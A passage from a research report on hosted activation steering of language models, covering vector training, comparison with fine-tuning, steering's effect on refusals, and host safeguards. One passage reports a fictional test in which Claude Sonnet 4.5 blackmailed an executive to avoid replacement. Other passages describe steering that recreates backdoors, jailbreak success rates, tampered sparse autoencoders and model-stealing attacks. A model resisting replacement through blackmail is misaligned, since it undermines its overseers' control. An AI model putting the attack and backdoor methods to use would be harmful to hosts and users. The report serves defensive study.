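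A further experiment showed that a vector can have effects that depend on the prompt even if the host always adds it. Wang and colleagues trained the model to choose risky options only when the prompt contained a trigger, which is known as a backdoor. A vector added at the last token of every prompt reproduced this behavior almost perfectly on new examples. The researchers suggest, with only preliminary evidence, that the vector changes what the last token attends to, so it draws in information from the trigger when there is one. Someone testing such a vector on ordinary prompts could easily miss its effect. Neither the vector nor the LoRA taught the model to report that it had a backdoor, which was the purpose of the original task.

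### What a user needs to train a vector

Unlike computing a difference vector, training a vector usually requires a gradient, which measures how fast the model's score would change as each number in the vector increased separately. Computing the gradient means working backwards from the output through the later layers. A catalogue interface returns text and sometimes feature values, neither of which contains the gradient.

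A free-vector interface may not return gradients either, but its users can train a vector elsewhere and upload it. If the model's weights are public, they can train the vector on their own copy. Otherwise a related model might be enough. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues moved vectors between models of the same family and size, and compared the resulting gain with the gain from the receiving model's own vectors. Vectors from the base Llama 3.1 8B produced 74% of that gain in the Instruct version, and those from the base Qwen2.5 1.5B produced 94%. Other transfers did much worse, and vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B lowered the scores of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training on a related model would mainly suit a user whose host serves a private fine-tune of a public model.

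A host could also accept examples from its users and train the vectors for them. That service would effectively be a fine-tuning API that saves a vector instead of a LoRA.

Users of a catalogue cannot train a new direction, but they may be able to tune the strengths of existing ones without gradients. Kulkarni and colleagues developed a gradient-free tuning method for TinyLoRA. It tries a setting, counts how many problems the model solves, and chooses the next setting using a statistical model of all the results so far. When tuning four or fewer numbers on models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, it usually matched or slightly beat gradient-based reinforcement learning. It was also much faster when the researchers tuned for accuracy with the model always choosing the most likely token. In that setup, on the larger models, it needed an average of 2,000 answers to pass the final accuracy that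 the gradient method reached with 101,000.

Nobody appears to have tested this method on a feature catalogue. It might work less well there, because TinyLoRA's four numbers control changes throughout the model, whereas four features may all act at one layer. But a user could run it through a catalogue interface, since it only requires sending requests and scoring the answers.

### Is it "zero data, no-code fine-tuning"?

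Ho described feature steering as "effectively zero data, no-code fine-tuning". This fairly describes the user's work, because the host has already done the training, but it describes the results less accurately. On AxBench, SAE features scored less than a third as high as LoRA. Ho also claimed that steering could achieve in minutes what would have taken months of fine-tuning, but the only measurements he published with this claim were of the length of a model's replies as he steered it to be concise. He recommended fine-tuning for adding new knowledge to a model.

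Ostermann and colleagues offer a broader comparison based on eight criteria:

- reliability, or stable behaviour across similar inputs;
- generalisation to situations outside the training data;
- specificity, or changing the target behaviour without affecting others;
- compute efficiency;
- data efficiency;
- composability, or how well several adaptations work together;
- usability;
- reversibility.

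They rated each method by reviewing published work. In the table, a plus means that researchers have commonly shown that the method works well, and a minus means that they regularly report a weakness or high cost. A zero means that results are mixed or that few people have studied the question.

| Criterion | Prompting | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Difference vectors | Trained steering | SAE features |
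|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0 | + | + | + | + | 0 |
| Generalisation | 0 | + | + | 0 | + | + |
| Specificity | 0 | − | 0 | + | + | + |
| Compute efficiency | + | − | + | + | 0 | − |
| Data efficiency | + | − | 0 | + | 0 | − |
| Composability | + | − | + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Usability | + | − | − | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversibility | + | − | + | + | + | + |

Ostermann and colleagues give SAE features a minus for both compute and data, the opposite of Ho's slogan. The two accounts differ because Ostermann and colleagues count the training of the SAE, which often takes 8 billion or more recorded activations. In a hosted service the host does that training, so the compute and data users need to steer with features are closer to what they need for prompting.

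Specificity is the only criterion on which all three kinds of steering rate higher than every other method, but these ratings are among the more doubtful. For difference vectors, the supporting evidence includes an experiment in which steering lowered MMLU scores by only 2% to 4%. But Anthropic and Yang et al. both found side effects in the steering experiments described earlier. If steering had been rated zero for mixed evidence, as prompting and LoRA were, it would lose this advantage.

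Ostermann and colleagues base their conclusion that steering is a distinct kind of adaptation on where it acts as well as on these ratings. They recommend steering for temporary or context-dependent changes, and methods that alter the weights for lasting changes that should apply broadly. The equivalence with a bias blurs this distinction. The same 8,192 numbers count as steering if a user sends them with every request and as fine-tuning if a developer stores them in the model, although the answers are identical. The researchers ran no experiments of their own for the comparison, and they call their ratings "indicative rather than definitive".

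### Uploading a LoRA instead

Some hosts of open-weight models let users upload their own LoRAs, which already allows something close to steering even if the host offers no steering controls. A rank-one LoRA adds (A·x)·B, which is the same vector at every token if A·x is constant. Language models often have a few activation dimensions whose values are very large and hardly change. Suppose one of these values always stays between 47 and 53. If A is 1/50 in that dimension and zero elsewhere, A·x stays between 0.94 and 1.06. Setting B to a·v then makes the LoRA add the steering vector v at every token, within 6% of the intended strength a. This takes no training, because the user can write the numbers directly into the file.

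The method has practical limits. As *ReFT* points out, LoRA changes weight matrices, and the residual stream has none of its own. The user therefore has to choose a matrix that writes to the residual stream, such as the attention output matrix. That matrix needs a suitably steady input, and the host must accept LoRAs for it.

A hosted LoRA can be as temporary as steering. Kulkarni and colleagues loaded each of their candidate settings into a running model as a separate LoRA and left the main weights untouched. A host can do the same with LoRAs from different users, so one copy of the model can serve each user a different variant. This is why Ostermann and colleagues give LoRA a plus for reversibility. Anyone who proposes treating steering more lightly because its effects end with the request would have to explain why hosted LoRAs should not be treated the same way.

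If a host already accepts uploaded LoRAs, adding ordinary steering mainly makes an existing ability easier to use. Adding LoRA uploads to a host that offers only basic steering would give users new abilities, because a LoRA can push in many directions at many layers and vary each push with the text, while a basic steering request adds the same vector throughout. Most fine-tuning APIs from developers of closed models fall between these two kinds of access. They train on a user's examples but do not accept finished LoRAs, so a user who wanted a particular steering vector would have to find training examples that produce it.

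## Does steering weaken a model's safety training?

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with serious harm. Steering doesn't change the weights, where that training is stored, but it can still affect refusals, even when the user steers for something harmless. In tests on open models, harmless-looking vectors often left refusals roughly unchanged, but some weakened them a great deal and others strengthened them.

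### Steering towards unrelated traits

In March 2026, Li, Fastowski and colleagues published *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, an audit of six open chat models with 3 to 32 billion weights. Four were sizes of Qwen2.5, and the others came from the Llama 2 and Gemma families. The researchers made difference vectors for nine traits with no explicit link to refusing, then sent the steered models 100 harmful requests. Another language model judged whether each answer gave real help.

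The 14-billion-weight Qwen model complied with 4% of the harmful requests without steering and 42% when steered towards one of these traits. Li and colleagues use this case as their opening example, but it is far from typical. When they sent the requests without an added jailbreak, most changes were under 15 percentage points, and this model's compliance rate moved up or down by an average of 3.3 points, or about three answers in 100. There were 54 settings (nine traits at six strengths), so a single change of 38 points would account for about a fifth of the total change.

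Steering changed compliance more when the researchers added simple jailbreaks to the requests. Depending on the trait, compliance rose by up to 57 points or fell by up to 50. With one kind of jailbreak, the average change was 1.4 points for the smallest Qwen model and between 12.7 and 20.6 for the three larger ones. Without jailbreaks, the larger models were no more sensitive to steering than the smallest.

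Ordinary capability tests would not have revealed the problem. Even at the strongest settings, steering toward the trait that produced the 42% result lowered the 14B model's MMLU score by at most 1.5 points and did not change its score on trivia questions.

### Steering for helpfulness or formatting

*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, February 2026) tested changes that a business might well want. The researchers steered three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights to refuse fewer harmless requests or, in a separate test, to answer in JSON, a standard data format. Both kinds of steering worked. In Gemma 7B, for example, refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%, and the share of valid JSON answers rose from 69% to 81%.

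The researchers then sent the models 400 harmful requests. Llama 3 8B complied with 2% of them without steering and 38.5% when steered to refuse less. This is not very surprising, since the vector was meant to reduce refusals and the host applied it to every request, harmful or not. Steering Llama 2 7B to produce JSON raised its compliance from 0% to 11.5%. This is better evidence of an unintended effect, because a data format has nothing to do with safety.

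Xiong and colleagues also tested automated jailbreaks by an attacker who could send text but could not see or change the steering. One attack succeeded against Llama 2 7B 77% of the time without steering, 95% when the model was steered to refuse less, and 89% when it was steered towards JSON. A developer with no bad intentions could similarly build a product on a steered variant, and its users could then exploit the weaker refusals without access to steering.

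According to the researchers, steering reduces refusals by changing the first few words of an answer. Safety training seems to act mainly on these words, and an answer that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal. Both kinds of steering changed the model's probabilities most at the first few tokens, where they made a refusal less likely, and the rest of the answer followed from that opening. This fits Zhu and Zhu's finding that steering only the start of an answer can be enough to produce a refusal.

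Steering also made the activations for harmful requests look more like those for harmless ones. The researchers drew a line separating the two groups on a two-dimensional map of the activations, and steering moved about 60% of the harmful requests across it. The map distorts distances, so the percentage is only a rough guide.

### Can narrow steering cause broad misbehaviour?

Fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering can do the same. They fine-tuned six open models on insecure code, derived steering vectors from the results, and used these vectors to steer the original models. The table gives the percentage of 313 harmful requests that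 received a harmful and coherent answer.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

All six models gave more harmful answers with steering than after fine-tuning, and the result was the same on a second set of requests. The steered answers also contained less stray code, which would make them easier to use.

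However, these vectors came from models that had learned to write insecure code, and vectors from models trained on secure code had no comparable effect. The study therefore shows that a vector can transfer broad misbehaviour from one model to another, but not that ordinary steering creates it. A user could supply such a vector through a free-vector interface, but a user limited to a catalogue could apply one only if the catalogue already contained something similar.

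The tests also measured something narrower than emergent misalignment. In earlier work, fine-tuned models could give disturbing answers to open-ended questions while still refusing direct requests for harmful help. Cao and colleagues tested only harmful requests, so their results are closer to a loss of refusals across many subjects.

All three studies used vectors computed from differences in activations, while catalogue users usually get SAE features. Catalogues may not be any safer. *STR* (2026), which presents a method for reducing side effects, cites a 2025 finding that harmless SAE features can also weaken safeguards.

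### Harmless fine-tuning also weakens refusals

Xiong and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary, harmless data and found that some became less safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports the same problem in newer models. Training a LoRA on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, made Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B substantially less safe, and training on harmful data reduced their safety more.

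*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that training speech-input models on specially selected harmless recordings raised their compliance with harmful requests from below 10% to as much as 87%. The models could still detect harmful requests but no longer refused them. Steering may work differently, since Xiong and colleagues found signs that it blurred the model's internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

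Researchers disagree on why harmless training has this effect. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) lists several earlier explanations, including a few unusual training examples and overly aggressive training settings. It argues instead that fine-tuning disrupts a refusal mechanism near the model's output.

The possibility of accidentally weakening refusals is therefore no reason to regulate steering more strictly or more lightly than fine-tuning. The size of the risk is hard to compare between the two methods, because neither Li and colleagues nor Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned their models on similar harmless data. Cao and colleagues compared both methods on the same models, but used harmful training data.

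### Steering that strengthens refusals

Some of the traits in Li and colleagues' audit made models refuse harmful requests more often. But one of them also made the Qwen models refuse harmless requests much more often. Turning up refusal directly is also known to make models refuse everything, so Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) left it out of *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark of steering's side effects.

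Conditional steering can avoid this by acting only on suspicious requests. Goodfire tested its conditional jailbreak defence on prompts from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and claimed a drastic improvement in robustness with no loss of performance and no added delay or cost. Goodfire was assessing its own product, but the design is sensible because a rule that leaves ordinary requests alone should cause few false refusals.

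A related method, activation capping, limits how far a model can drift from its usual character. Researchers in two fellowship programmes, one of them Anthropic's, found a direction in several open models that is associated with behaving like a helpful assistant. Capping pulls a model's activation back when it leaves its normal range along this direction, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. According to Anthropic, this stabilised models in situations that would otherwise have led to harmful answers. Neuronpedia's *Assistant Axis* (2026) lets visitors chat with a capped and an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B side by side.

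Conditional steering still has side effects. Siu and colleagues used it to stop Llama 3.1 8B from contradicting or misreading the text it was given. The model began to partly comply with harmful requests, became more biased, and got worse at moral judgements. When they used it to reduce bias, the condition often triggered on the wrong prompts. *Topological Steering* (2026), which presents a method for improving refusals, warns that better-looking activations can create false confidence and recommends using such methods alongside independent monitoring.

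### Can a host predict the side effects?

A trait's name doesn't reliably predict how steering it will affect refusals. Some results in Li and colleagues' audit made intuitive sense, such as flattery making a model more compliant, but others did not. This also limits what a host can achieve by filtering features by label. Steering toward the same goal can have opposite effects in different models. When Siu and colleagues steered models to make fewer things up, one model's political answers moved 25 percentage points to the right and another's moved 28 points to the left. They concluded that side effects depend on the combination of method, model and target.

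Li and colleagues proposed checking how much each steering vector overlaps with the direction in a model's activation space associated with refusing. For harmful requests without jailbreaks, the overlap strongly predicted whether a vector would raise or lower compliance, with correlations between −0.78 and −0.96. But removing the overlapping part from the vectors reduced their effect on compliance by only 11% to 25% on average.

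A larger study found that the check did not work. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models towards about 50 behaviours each and measured the effect on 67. Overlap with the refusal direction did not correlate positively with the measured change in refusals. The two studies shared only one model, Qwen2.5 7B. Li and colleagues had only nine vectors per model and tested clearly harmful requests, while Ong and colleagues' safety prompts were borderline. Until someone resolves the disagreement, a host should not treat low overlap as evidence that a vector is safe.

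Ong and colleagues also found that steering towards one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Random vectors changed scores by about 0.007. Much of the variation in side effects was in whether steering made answers longer and more thorough, or shorter. Side effects on safety did not follow a common pattern across model families.

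The researchers then trained a forecasting method on 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model. For the side effects it ranked as largest, the method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. A host has the model weights that the method needs, so it could use the method to decide what to test first, but the predictions would still be wrong in at least a fifth of these cases.

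### Do these results apply to closed frontier models?

The audits covered open models with at most 32 billion weights, and some were old, such as Llama 2, which dates from 2023. Newer closed models may have safety training that is harder to disturb. But Li and colleagues found no sign that larger models were safer under steering, and the larger Qwen models were more sensitive with jailbreaks.

Some direct evidence comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study of how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions. In one fictional test, an AI system learned that it was about to be replaced and found compromising information about the executive responsible. The Decoder reports that the model chose blackmail in 22% of cases, and that steering towards despair raised this rate while steering towards calm lowered it. The 22%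 came from an earlier, unreleased version of the model, according to IT Brief Australia. The experiment did not test refusals, but it shows that steering can make a closed model's conduct better or worse.

Closed models usually also have filters that check requests and answers, which the open-model audits did not include. Steering does not change the text of a request, so a request filter should work as before. An answer filter would still check any harmful text the model produced, but steering might change the style or format enough that the filter makes more mistakes.

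Filters lower the overall risk but do not necessarily remove the effect of steering. Suppose a filter catches nine in ten harmful answers. If the model complies with 4% of harmful requests, a harmful answer reaches the user for 0.4% of them. If steering raises compliance to 42%, that figure rises to 4.2%, about ten times as many. The audits are therefore good evidence that steering could weaken refusals in a closed model, but their percentages do not measure how often harmful answers would reach its users.

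### Testing steered variants

Steering raised the model's compliance with harmful requests from 4% to 42% without changing its weights, so a safety evaluation of the unsteered model would have found only the lower rate. Cao and colleagues argue that evaluations should test the steering a host deploys as well as the weights. Xiong and colleagues recommend testing a model with and without steering before release, and again whenever the vector, the layers or the strength changes.

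A host can do this for its own steering or for a saved variant that a developer wants to use in a product, since either can go through the same tests as a fine-tuned model before anyone uses it. A service that lets users change the settings with each request is much harder to test. A catalogue of 65,536 features at 32 strengths gives about 2.1 million settings when users steer one feature at a time. Testing each setting on Xiong and colleagues' 400 harmful requests would require about 840 million answers. Steering two features at a time would give 2.2 trillion settings. The host could test only a sample, and Li and colleagues' audit suggests that a sample could easily miss the few settings that do the most damage.

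The choice of tests also matters. Siu and colleagues found that steering hardly affected reasoning scores, even when it changed other behaviour considerably. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) points out that an earlier study recommended steering a model during fine-tuning because this preserved the model's abilities, but that the study did not test refusals.

Testing only at the maximum strength could also miss harmful answers that appear at lower strengths. In one of Cao and colleagues' experiments on Qwen3.5 27B, harmful answers peaked at 37% at a moderate strength. They fell to zero at the highest strength because the model could barely produce coherent text, with only 4 of its 313 answers coherent.

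## What can a host see and restrict?

The form of a user's request determines what a host can check before running it. A prompt is text, so a person or a filter can read it. For fine-tuning, the host can read the customer's dataset before training and test the finished model before the customer uses it. A catalogue request is a short list of features and strengths, while a free vector is several thousand unlabelled numbers.

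| What the user sends | What the host can learn by reading it | What the host can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt | Usually the user's aim | Disguised requests, such as jailbreaks |
| A fine-tuning dataset | The behaviour shown in the examples | Side effects of training, such as weaker refusals after harmless examples |
| Catalogue features and strengths | Each feature's label and how far the user turned it | Effects that the labels don't describe, and effects of the combination |
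| A free vector | Its length, and how closely it matches directions the host already knows | The effect of any part that matches nothing known |

A catalogue request seems easiest to review, since ten labels fit on a few lines. A free vector is harder, but a host can still measure its cosine similarity with other vectors. This is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A host with an SAE can compare an uploaded vector with every direction in its catalogue and find, for instance, that it points mostly towards pirate talk. The host can also run the model on a few texts with the vector applied and record which features change. Neither check explains any part of the vector that matches no feature, and SAEs leave a sizeable part of a model's activations unexplained.

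### Removing features

Goodfire removed about 30% of the features in its SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% of those in its SAE for Llama 3.3 70B. These figures include dead features, which hardly ever activate, so they overstate how many features Goodfire considered harmful. Goodfire did not say how many were dead, and the gap between the two percentages may be due more to dead features than to harmful ones.

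Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of crime, which came from the chat data Goodfire had used to train the SAEs. Goodfire argued that publishing SAEs for these models would not meaningfully affect risks such as biological weapons, because the models were not capable enough. That argument would be weaker for a more capable model, and Goodfire said it would develop safety evaluations as it scaled up its work.

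Removing harmful features from the catalogue stops users from finding them by searching, but a user can still rebuild a removed direction from permitted ones, as in the earlier example where (1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to (1, 1). A host could catch this by comparing the sum of the requested directions with every direction it has removed. In the example, the two match exactly, with a cosine similarity of 1. The SAE for Llama 3.1 8B has about 65,000 features, so a host that removed 30% of them would have nearly 20,000 directions to check. Comparing one vector of 4,096 numbers with 20,000 others takes about 80 million multiplications, roughly 1% of the computation the model does to produce one token. The host would still have to decide how close a match to refuse, and the check covers only directions the host already considers harmful.

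### Do labels describe effects?

A host that removes features by label relies on a description of the texts that activate them. Anthropic concluded from its tests on Claude 3 Sonnet that there is no inherent reason for those texts to match what a feature does when someone turns it up. For example, turning up the feature labelled "gender bias awareness" raised the model's scores for both gender bias and age bias. Anthropic tested only 29 of the model's millions of features, so its results do not show how common such mismatches are. Goodfire's catalogue for Llama 3.3 70B had clusters of features with labels that differed only slightly, and the company said it had not yet verified that their effects were distinct.

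Testing every feature's effect would be an obvious improvement, and a basic test takes little computation. To compute the output score described earlier, Arad and colleagues ran the model once per feature on the neutral phrase "In my experience," with that feature turned up strongly. They then measured how probable the model made the tokens that the feature's direction promotes. At about five tokens per run, testing 65,536 features would take roughly as much computation as writing 1,100 answers of 300 tokens each. In a sample of features from two Gemma 2 models, even a low threshold on this score excluded about 60%.

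However, the output score was designed to find features that steer well, while a host needs to find features that do harm. A feature with a low score did not promote its expected tokens, but it might still change the model in other ways. High output scores were concentrated in the last third of Gemma's layers, while features in the middle tended to score low for both input and output. Ember's SAEs were about 60% of the way through their models. If Llama follows the same pattern, a host would learn little from the scores of many of Ember's features. A more useful safety test would be to turn up each feature, send the model harmful requests and record how it answers.

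Even that test could miss effects that appear only at other strengths. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature of Qwen3 1.7B that was active when the model disclaimed having thoughts or emotions. On questions such as "Are you sentient?", 87.5% of unsteered answers contained a disclaimer. Turning the feature up to a strength of 500 lowered the figure to 34.4% rather than raising it, and the model often claimed to be deep in contemplation instead. Most of these answers were repetitive, so some of the change was probably due to damage to the model's output.

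Turning down a similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result. Disclaimers fell from 97% to 61% of answers, the share of answers written as "we" rose from 6% to 100%, and the text was about as varied as without steering. A reviewer who had read the label would have expected fewer disclaimers but not the use of "we". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 features in the Qwen model and found no other coherent switch of this kind, although strong steering damaged that model's text so much that the screen could have missed some.

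The effects of steering a feature can also depend on the prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports that turning a feature up or down usually moves the model's output in several directions at once, and that the effects of features involved in tasks such as copying text vary with the context. Testing each feature therefore only partly solves the problem with labels. It would catch a feature that does obvious harm on its own, at strengths and on prompts similar to those tested.

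### Testing combinations

A catalogue of n features has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. The table shows the numbers for 65,536 features and the time a host running 1,000 tests a second would need to test every set once at one strength.

| Features in the request | Possible sets | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65,536 | About a minute |
| 2 | 2,147,450,880 | 25 days |
| 3 | 46,910,348,656,640 | Nearly 1,500 years |
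| 10 | About 4 × 10⁴¹ | About 10³¹ years |

Trying 32 strengths for each feature would multiply the number of triples by 32,768. Removing 30% of the features would still leave about 16 trillion triples.

The effect of changing several features together is not always the sum of their separate effects, so a host can't safely skip checking combinations. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen took three features of the Qwen model, labelled for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos, and asked the model for things unrelated to any of them, such as a recipe for tomato soup. Turning down any one feature left the recipe intact, but turning down all three at the same strength sometimes produced text laid out like a recipe and filled with meaningless codes.

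A strict automatic check found this pattern in 7 of 72 answers. It appeared in none of 360 answers when the researchers turned down five other sets of three features, and in 6 of 2,400 when they pushed the activations about as far in random directions. Turning down the other sets also damaged the answers, often by making the text repetitive, but did not produce the codes. In Gemma 2 2B, turning up three features together ruined 58% of the answers to unrelated requests, while turning up just one of them at the same strength ruined none.

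These experiments show that tests of single features can miss what a combination does. They used small models and measured whether the text was damaged, not whether it was harmful, so they do not show that harmless features can become dangerous in combination.

A host that allowed only one feature per request could test every feature in its catalogue, at least on a few prompts and at a few strengths. How much this would limit users depends on what they want to do. Louapre gained almost nothing from steering eight Eiffel Tower features instead of one. But *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* builds each steering vector from many features, comparing sets of 100 to 1,500. A limit of ten features per request would rule out methods like this and still leave far too many combinations to test.

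### Limiting steering strength

A host should limit the length of the combined steering vector, because a limit on each feature's strength still lets users move the activation further by adding features. If n features point at right angles to one another, turning each up to a strength of a moves the activation by a·√n, so ten features move it about 3.2 times as far as one. Ten features that point in similar directions move it further, up to ten times as far. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's three features on Qwen together moved it 1.91 times as far as one at the same strength. Limiting the vector's length also works for free vectors.

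The right limit also differs between models. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured an average activation length of about 1,577 in the Qwen model, 772 in Gemma 2 2B and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B. A push of length 10 is less than 1% of the typical activation in Qwen but 29% in Llama.

Limits on steering strength are good at preventing gibberish, as the shared range in Anthropic's tests suggests. But pushes of the same length can have very different effects, as the comparison with random directions showed. A limit also does little to prevent harmful answers when they are most common at moderate strengths, as in one of Cao and colleagues' experiments.

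### Filters, vetting and terms

Goodfire said it monitored and filtered both user inputs to Ember and the models' outputs. An input filter that checks only the text can pass a harmless question even when the steering settings will distort the answer. An output filter is more useful here because it checks the result, so the host does not have to predict what a combination of features will do.

Output filters usually check one answer at a time, so they are poor at detecting changes in averages. A model steered to be 13% more biased about age might never write a sentence that looks unusual on its own. To detect the change, a host would have to compare many steered answers with unsteered ones.

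Hosts can also choose who gets access. Anthropic asked applicants for its steering preview who they were and how they planned to use it. Goodfire let safety researchers apply to study the features it had removed, and assessed each request. Vetting discourages deliberate misuse because the host knows who its users are, but it does much less to prevent accidents. A developer who accidentally weakened a model's refusals while steering it toward JSON output, as in Xiong and colleagues' experiment, would probably pass any reasonable background check.

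Anthropic's terms dealt with accidents better. They barred production use, so any unexpected effects would mostly have reached the testers. To address deliberate misuse, the terms banned bypassing Claude's ethical training, and Anthropic could enforce the ban through its right to monitor use and revoke access.

Goodfire's current terms are more general because they cover all its hosted software. Under the *Master Services Agreement*, the company may monitor customers' use, and it may suspend access if someone uses the service illegally or creates a security risk. Customers may not reverse engineer the software and are liable for everything done through their access. The list of forbidden uses does not include weakening a model's safety training. A rule against this may matter less when customers are working on their own models, as many of Goodfire's now are.

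### Keeping logs and testing variants

A host cannot enforce its terms without some record of what users did. Steering settings take up little space: at the sizes calculated earlier, a million catalogue requests with ten features each would fill about 27 megabytes, and a million free vectors about 16 gigabytes. If a host later learned that a feature was harmful, it could find every request that had used it, and search for free vectors that pointed in a similar direction to that feature. It could also rerun a suspicious request with and without steering if it had kept the user's text, but storing that text makes the log more sensitive. Logs cannot prevent the first harmful answer, though they can help a host stop later ones.

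Testing a saved variant avoids the problem of counting combinations. Goyal and Daumé distinguish three things such a test should cover. The first is whether the model remains fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities. The second is whether it keeps behaviour closely related to the target. In their example, steering makes a model refuse fewer harmless requests, so the test would include checking that it still refuses harmful ones. The third is whether that related behaviour holds up when the inputs change. A variant could pass the first two checks and still fail when users word their requests differently.

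Overall scores can hide problems even in a well-chosen test. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* examined steering against social bias and found that it reduced stereotyped outputs, as intended, in models without fine-tuning. In fine-tuned models it mainly reduced unrelated outputs, which the overall scores did not reveal. Automatic checks for broken text can also miss problems. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that common checks for repeated words and very short answers flagged no failures in some sets of answers whose vocabulary was only about a third as varied as normal. Hosts should therefore also read a sample of a variant's answers.

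### Risks to the host and other users

Some steering services also let users read activations, which creates a privacy risk. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost always produce different activations and presents a method for recovering the exact prompt from them. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) also treats stored or transmitted activations as a complete copy of the user's input. A host that logs activations therefore needs to protect them as carefully as users' messages. An error that sent one customer's activations to another could reveal the first customer's text, and activations could also reveal private instructions that a developer has put in a prompt. Returning only the labels of the strongest features would reveal less but could still give away the subject of the text.

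A host that uses someone else's SAE also has to trust whoever trained it. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) showed that a tampered SAE can change a model's behaviour while several standard measures of the SAE's quality stay close to normal. A host can reduce this risk by getting SAEs from a trusted source and comparing the model's answers with and without the SAE, although the test may not include the inputs that trigger the change.

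The host's other concern is that users could learn secret details of a private model. Activations directly reveal the width of the residual stream, and perhaps much more. Developers of closed models have already faced a version of this problem, even though they gave users much more limited controls.

### A precedent from 2024

Several developers once let customers see log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to its most likely next tokens. They also offered logit bias, which adds a number chosen by the customer to a token's score before the softmax. Logit bias is a little like steering applied after the last layer. In the toy model, adding 2 to the score for "Ahoy" raises its probability from 18% to 62%, the same as steering towards pirate talk at a strength of 2. OpenAI let customers adjust the scores of up to 300 tokens at once, each by between −100 and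 100.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that customers could use these options to work out part of a closed model. For less than $20, the researchers recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models almost exactly, apart from a mathematical transformation they could not determine. They also found the length of the activations in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently estimated that length at about 4,096 numbers. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, but nobody had previously extracted such precise information from a deployed language model.

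OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues told them about the problem, making the attack harder or more expensive. The researchers had suggested several defences, all of which would make the service less useful. For example, a host could let customers list tokens to ban instead of setting logit bias, but customers could then no longer make a word slightly more likely.

Later models have often come without these options. In 2025, Microsoft listed log-probabilities and logit bias, along with several ordinary sampling controls, as unsupported for the OpenAI reasoning models it hosted. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports, quoting an error message, that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. Neither page gives the 2024 research as the reason, and the developers may have had other reasons. Still, customers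 who relied on these options would have lost them on the newer models, and a closed developer that offered steering might withdraw it too.

One of the suggested defences would carry over to steering fairly easily. Carlini and colleagues' attack was about ten times cheaper when a customer could both set a logit bias and see log-probabilities, so they proposed allowing either option but not both in the same request. OpenAI had already made a similar change in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining log-probabilities with an option that repeated the prompt in the response. A steering host could likewise refuse to return activations from a steered request. Conditional steering would still work, because the host can check the watched feature without showing the user its value.

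## How do access categories and laws classify steering?

Most of the schemes researchers have proposed for classifying AI model access rank access by what users can see or by how the developer releases the model, so hosted steering doesn't fit them well. European Union law has two tests for when someone who changes a model, or a product built on one, takes on the original provider's duties, but neither mentions steering.

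### Steering as structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes an arrangement in which a developer keeps an AI system on its own servers and lets people use it remotely. The aim is to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading while preserving access to safe ones. The developer must restrict how people use the system and stop them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse engineering it. Cloud services suit this because users never get a copy of the software.

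Hosted steering fits part of this description well. The model stays on the host's servers, and the host can refuse any request. But the service exists to let users modify how the model works, which a structured-access developer would normally try to prevent. Shevlane's concern was unauthorised modification, and a host that publishes a catalogue of changes has authorised them. A host with a free-vector interface authorises changes it has never examined, so its permission means much less.

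Reverse engineering is a separate concern that arises mainly when a service also returns activations. A developer following Shevlane's approach could offer steering without returning activations.

### What can an auditor see?

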